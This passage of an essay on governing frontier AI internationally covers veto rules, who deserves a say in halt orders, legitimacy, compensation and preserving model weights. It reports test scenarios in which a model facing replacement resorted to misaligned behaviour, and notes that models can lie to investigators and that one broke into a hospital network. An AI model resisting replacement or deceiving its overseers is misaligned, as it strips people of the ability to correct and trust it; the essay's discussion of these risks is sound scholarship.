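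States that give up a veto may find another way to protect themselves. Since 1995, a ruling in a World Trade Organization dispute has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States accepted this rule but later refused to approve new appeal judges, and the appeals court stopped working in December 2019. An AI treaty without a veto would need a rule for filling vacancies when a member refuses to cooperate.

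A veto also protects its holder's training runs only when the body has to vote to stop them. If a run needs every member's permission to begin, any member's veto stops it. The United States and China might find this easier to accept than majority rule, since each would lose the veto that protects its own runs but gain one over the other's. Each would also have to accept that a rival could delay its companies for purely commercial reasons.

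Different decisions could therefore have different rules. Inspections could go ahead unless a large majority objected, and a simple majority could publish factual findings. The largest training runs could require permission from every major AI power. Sanctions could remain with individual governments and the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. A country with a veto could then block Security Council sanctions against itself but could not, on its own, stop inspectors from discovering that it had cheated, which is roughly what Acheson wanted in 1946.

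The chemical weapons precedent may still be too optimistic. The great powers gave up chemical weapons partly because these had little military use, whereas the United States and China both expect AI to make them richer and stronger. In that respect, their position is closer to the Soviet Union's in 1946. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, had warned that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*), and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

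## People without a seat, and the AI itself

If the United States and China each held a key to the world's largest training runs, the other 191 members of the United Nations would hold none. Their citizens would still lose a service whenever the two powers halted a model, and would be in danger if the two powers let a harmful one run.

Political theorists have two main answers to the question of who deserves a say in such decisions. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects. The all-subjected principle includes everyone whom a decision binds, meaning that a government claims authority over them and can punish them for disobeying.

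### Two principles and two decisions

In an isolated country, both principles include the same people. The political theorist Robert Goodin, in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), suggests Japan just before Commodore Perry's ships arrived as an example, because Japanese laws then neither bound nor affected people elsewhere. A frontier model is close to the opposite case, because people all over the world use it through a few companies' servers.

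The June order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, so foreign users had an obvious interest in it. Whether they were subject to it is harder to say. On a narrow reading they were not, because only Anthropic had to obey it. But the political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that border controls coerce the people they keep out, who should therefore have a say in them, and an order that excludes people by nationality works much like a border. Goodin adds that states increasingly write laws that apply to foreigners abroad, such as laws against planning terrorism. US export rules also reach abroad, so a German company that passes controlled American technology to a third country may be breaking US law.

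The principles differ most when officials decide not to act. Suppose the Commerce Department learns that a model could help someone design a pandemic virus, but leaves the model running. The department has given no orders, so people in Peru are not subject to any, although the virus would reach them too.

| | An order that bars foreign users | A decision to leave a dangerous model running |
|---|---|---|
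| All-affected principle | Users who lose the model, and people who rely on those users, such as hospital patients | Everyone the model could harm, possibly the whole world |
| All-subjected principle, narrow reading | The developer and the people who live under that government's laws | The people who live under that government's laws |
| All-subjected principle, broad reading | The same people, plus the foreigners whom the order keeps out | The same people, plus foreigners whom that government's other laws bind |

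Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes cancer-detection systems that were trained on data from rich countries and misdiagnose patients in poorer ones. A government that lets a company keep exporting such a system is making a decision that affects patients who cannot vote in its elections.

### Why "everyone affected" may mean everyone

Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, showed that the all-affected principle is very hard to limit. Suppose only people whom a decision actually affects may vote on it. A halt order affects the programmer in Lagos only if the council issues it, so nobody would know who should have voted until after the vote. The result also depends on who votes, so the rule is circular.

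The obvious fix is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect, but someone also has to choose the options. A council debating whether to restrict one model could instead debate giving every country a copy of it, or banning all models. If people should have a say in anything that might affect them, they should also have a say in which options are debated. Goodin concludes that nearly everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on nearly everything.

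*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but points out that the principle can then no longer do its original job of drawing the boundaries of an electorate. One response is to include everyone and give more weight to those with more at stake, an idea that Angell and Huseby examine in *The All Affected Principle*. Suppose 1,000 hospital patients would each lose 100 units of well-being if a model went offline, while 50,000 other people would each lose one unit to fraud if it stayed online. With equal votes, the halt wins by 50,000 to 1,000. If votes are proportional to stakes, the patients win by 100,000 to 50,000. Another scheme gives everyone the same total number of votes to spread over many decisions, so the patients could use most of theirs on this one. Proportional weights would be unworkable in an emergency, because nobody could measure the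 stakes in time and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

Robert Dahl, who argued against leaving nuclear strategy to experts, thought the all-affected principle was probably the best general rule of inclusion we would find. He also repeated a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that the friend's people should vote in US elections. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray 2024) sets out several objections to taking such suggestions literally. Anna Stilz argues that outsiders who do not share a community's values could undermine its self-government. Joseph Carens, writing about immigration, thinks what a government decides matters more than who takes part.

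Carens's point applies well to a dangerous model. The Peruvians' claim that others should not expose them to a pandemic does not depend on whether they have a vote. Still, officials are more likely to overlook a claim if nobody is there to make it. Fung and Gray mention weaker forms of influence than voting, including a right to speak and a duty on officials to review how a decision affects outsiders. An emergency body could complete such a review in a day.

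### Legitimacy without a world electorate

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes a standard of legitimacy for international bodies that cannot be fully democratic. It rejects three simpler standards. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments are tyrannies with no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies is better, but weak democracies often have little choice but to join an institution, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. Global democracy would need a global public that debates common problems, and no such public exists.

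Their own standard still includes a presumption that democracies that respect their citizens' rights must keep consenting to the institution. The institution must also not persistently violate basic human rights, must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly improve on, and must live up to its own procedures and goals. These are matters of degree, and an institution that falls short on one may still be legitimate if the alternatives are grim. The institution must also justify its important policies publicly, give outsiders the information to check them, and be willing to reconsider whom it answers to and for what.

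Buchanan and Keohane emphasize information because insiders always know more than outsiders. If a seller won't let a mechanic inspect a used car, the buyer can reasonably assume something is wrong with it, and outsiders can assume the same of an institution that won't answer questions. Information scattered among many outside groups also restrains officials, because they can't predict when someone will put the pieces together.

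A council made up only of the United States and China would start at a disadvantage under this standard, because it would need the continuing consent of democracies it had left out. Any emergency body would also struggle to show that its halt orders brought benefits, since months without an incident are almost no evidence that an order prevented one. Its legitimacy would therefore depend largely on outside critics, and few critics of AI can check the facts for themselves. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind fields like human rights and the environment, where many independent groups can collect evidence, such as photographs of a polluted river. Testing a suspended model requires access to its weights. An AI body would have to give its critics that access, for example by letting research groups from several countries, including non-members, run the preserved model under supervision.

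In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), the Stockholm University political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal object to judging AI governance only by its outcomes. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, they argue that this approach treats governance as carrying out an agenda that someone has already set, and that the people AI affects should set the goals together. By their reasoning, an emergency body could halt the right models and still lack legitimacy, because a few experts had decided which dangers counted.

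Erman and Furendal distinguish "democratic agents" from "agents of democracy". An election or a chain of delegation gives democratic agents the authority to decide on people's behalf, while agents of democracy promote values such as transparency without that authority. A technology company can at best be an agent of democracy. Amazon represented only itself when it reported the Fable jailbreak, though the report may have served the public. States can delegate authority to a non-governmental organisation, as they did when the Geneva Conventions gave the Red Cross a role in monitoring humanitarian law. They could give a similar organisation the right to inspect halt orders and speak for users abroad.

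The public would have to set goals beforehand, because it cannot do so during a 90-minute ultimatum. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes, ideally, deliberations in many countries, ending in a global citizens' assembly. Because there may not be time for that, it recommends starting with a worldwide online consultation. This would be faster, but the people who chose to take part might not be typical of the public, and companies or governments could flood it with fake responses. Dahl's randomly chosen citizens would be a better guide to what the public would think after studying the question.

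### Reasons and compensation for outsiders

Both approaches would require an emergency body to explain itself to people outside its membership. It could publish an estimate of the harm abroad with each halt order. Foreign governments could submit questions and receive answers by a fixed date. The body should also explain a decision to leave a model running after a credible warning, although it may have to wait until attackers can no longer use the information. Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, consider robust legal frameworks essential. These duties need to be in binding law because a body could drop a voluntary promise.

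Neither approach makes compensation a central requirement, but it is one of the few things that can help people after a decision they had no part in. The Trail smelter case is a precedent for compensating foreigners when a government fails to stop a private company from harming them. In the early twentieth century, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ordered Canada to pay $78,000 in 1938, and held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury of this kind in another. A government that knew a model was dangerous and let it run might owe similar compensation to victims abroad, although an epidemic is much harder to trace to a model than fumes are to a smelter.

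If governments had to pay only for harm from models they failed to halt, officials would have a financial reason to halt too many. Compensation should therefore also go to users who lost a model under an order that a reviewer later found unjustified. This could make officials too hesitant to halt models, but a fund financed by developers would reduce the pressure on any one agency's budget.

Speaking to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV asked that people be able to examine and challenge decisions about AI, with "appropriate remedies for any harm caused", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. He said the "most urgent" challenge was to find international institutions to put ethical principles into practice (Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026)).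 He also rejected the idea that AI systems should have rights.

### The AI as a witness

An emergency body might question an AI model to find out what happened, or it might let someone argue that a halt would wrong the model. Questioning the model does not require the body to take a view on whether the model is conscious.

A model that broke into a hospital network may be able to explain what it was trying to do, and investigators can compare its answers with the logs. But models can be wrong about how they work, and they can lie. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced being taken offline and replaced. The model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but resorted to "concerning misaligned behaviors" when it had no other options.

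An emergency body should treat a model's account of itself like testimony from a witness who has something to gain. A persuasive model might also turn the body against a justified order. Investigators could reduce that risk by questioning the model in isolation and checking its factual claims before the body reads the transcript.

### The AI as a party

The best-known case for taking an AI's possible interests seriously is *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report by the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo with eight co-authors. They argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or will be agents with enough capacity to plan and pursue goals that their interests matter morally. They do not claim that any existing system is conscious. They recommend that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies for treating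 them appropriately.

Their argument does not require settling what consciousness is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness and, if it is, a 10 percent chance that a particular model performs it. That person should think there is at least a 2 percent chance that the model is conscious. That chance is far too small to outweigh a serious threat to human lives, so it could not override a well-founded halt order. But it may be enough to rule out destroying the model carelessly when there is an easy alternative.

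Long, Sebo and their co-authors also warn about the opposite mistake. If people care for machines that have no interests, they may neglect humans and animals that do.

Leo objects to legal personhood for AI because AI systems have no experiences, bodies or relationships and so are "tools, not persons". He also argues that personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity", as Arab News reports. *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, an article in Letters from Leo, a newsletter that supports the pope, warns that when a family asks who is responsible for a child's death after months of conversations with a chatbot, the company could point to its model as an actor with rights of its own.

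That is a good reason not to make a model legally responsible for what it does, but its possible interests may still matter. The law forbids cruelty to dogs and still holds owners liable when their dogs bite. An emergency body could likewise appoint someone to speak for a model's possible interests while holding the developer responsible for everything the model did.

Leo's claim about experience is harder to assess. In a passage reprinted as *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, he acknowledges that the internal representations and computational processes of AI systems remain unknown. His claim therefore rests on a view of what experience requires, including a body and a life that matures through relationships, rather than on an inspection of those processes. Some scientists also believe that only living things can be conscious, and if they are right, no amount of computation will produce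 an AI with feelings. But researchers have not settled the question, and an emergency body cannot settle it either.

A developer would also have a conflict of interest in speaking for its model. If it wants its product back, it could present its own losses as the model's suffering. The developer also trains the model, so it could make the model object to being switched off or say it doesn't mind. A model's spokesperson would therefore need to be independent of both the developer and the government.

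### Keeping the weights

Developers have begun to act on this uncertainty. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It gives four reasons, of which the model's own welfare is the most speculative. Keeping the weights also allows later research, and it helps users who value a particular model if the company can bring that model back. The fourth reason is safety, because a model that expects to be replaced and has no other recourse may misbehave.

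Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it and records any preferences it has about future models, but does not promise to act on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. The model asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who would miss a particular model, and the company took steps on both. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

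In November 2025, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, and that much remained to be done. One gap is that the promise binds only Anthropic. It would not stop a government from ordering deletion, and it ends if the company does. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve weights would apply only to models under a halt order.

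Preserving a model instead of deleting it lets researchers investigate later whether it had interests. If they develop a reliable test for consciousness in 2035, they could apply it to the stored model and restart the model if there were good reason to. If the model had been deleted, they might never learn whether officials had destroyed something that mattered. If the model turns out to have been only a tool, society will have paid for some storage. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

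Stored weights may not preserve everything that matters. Thousands of copies of a model can run at once, each with its own conversation, and philosophers disagree about whether any interests would belong to the weights, to a running copy or to the character that users talk to. Keeping the conversation records too would preserve more of the evidence but raise privacy problems.

Security is the main argument for deletion. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, a thief who copied its weights might cause far more harm than deletion would. Before approving deletion, a judge should hear from someone who argues against it on the model's behalf and ask whether the weights could be stored more safely. One option is to encrypt the weights and divide the key among five institutions in different countries, so that any three, but no fewer, could restore the model. Some of those institutions could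 be in countries that have no seat on the body that ordered the halt.
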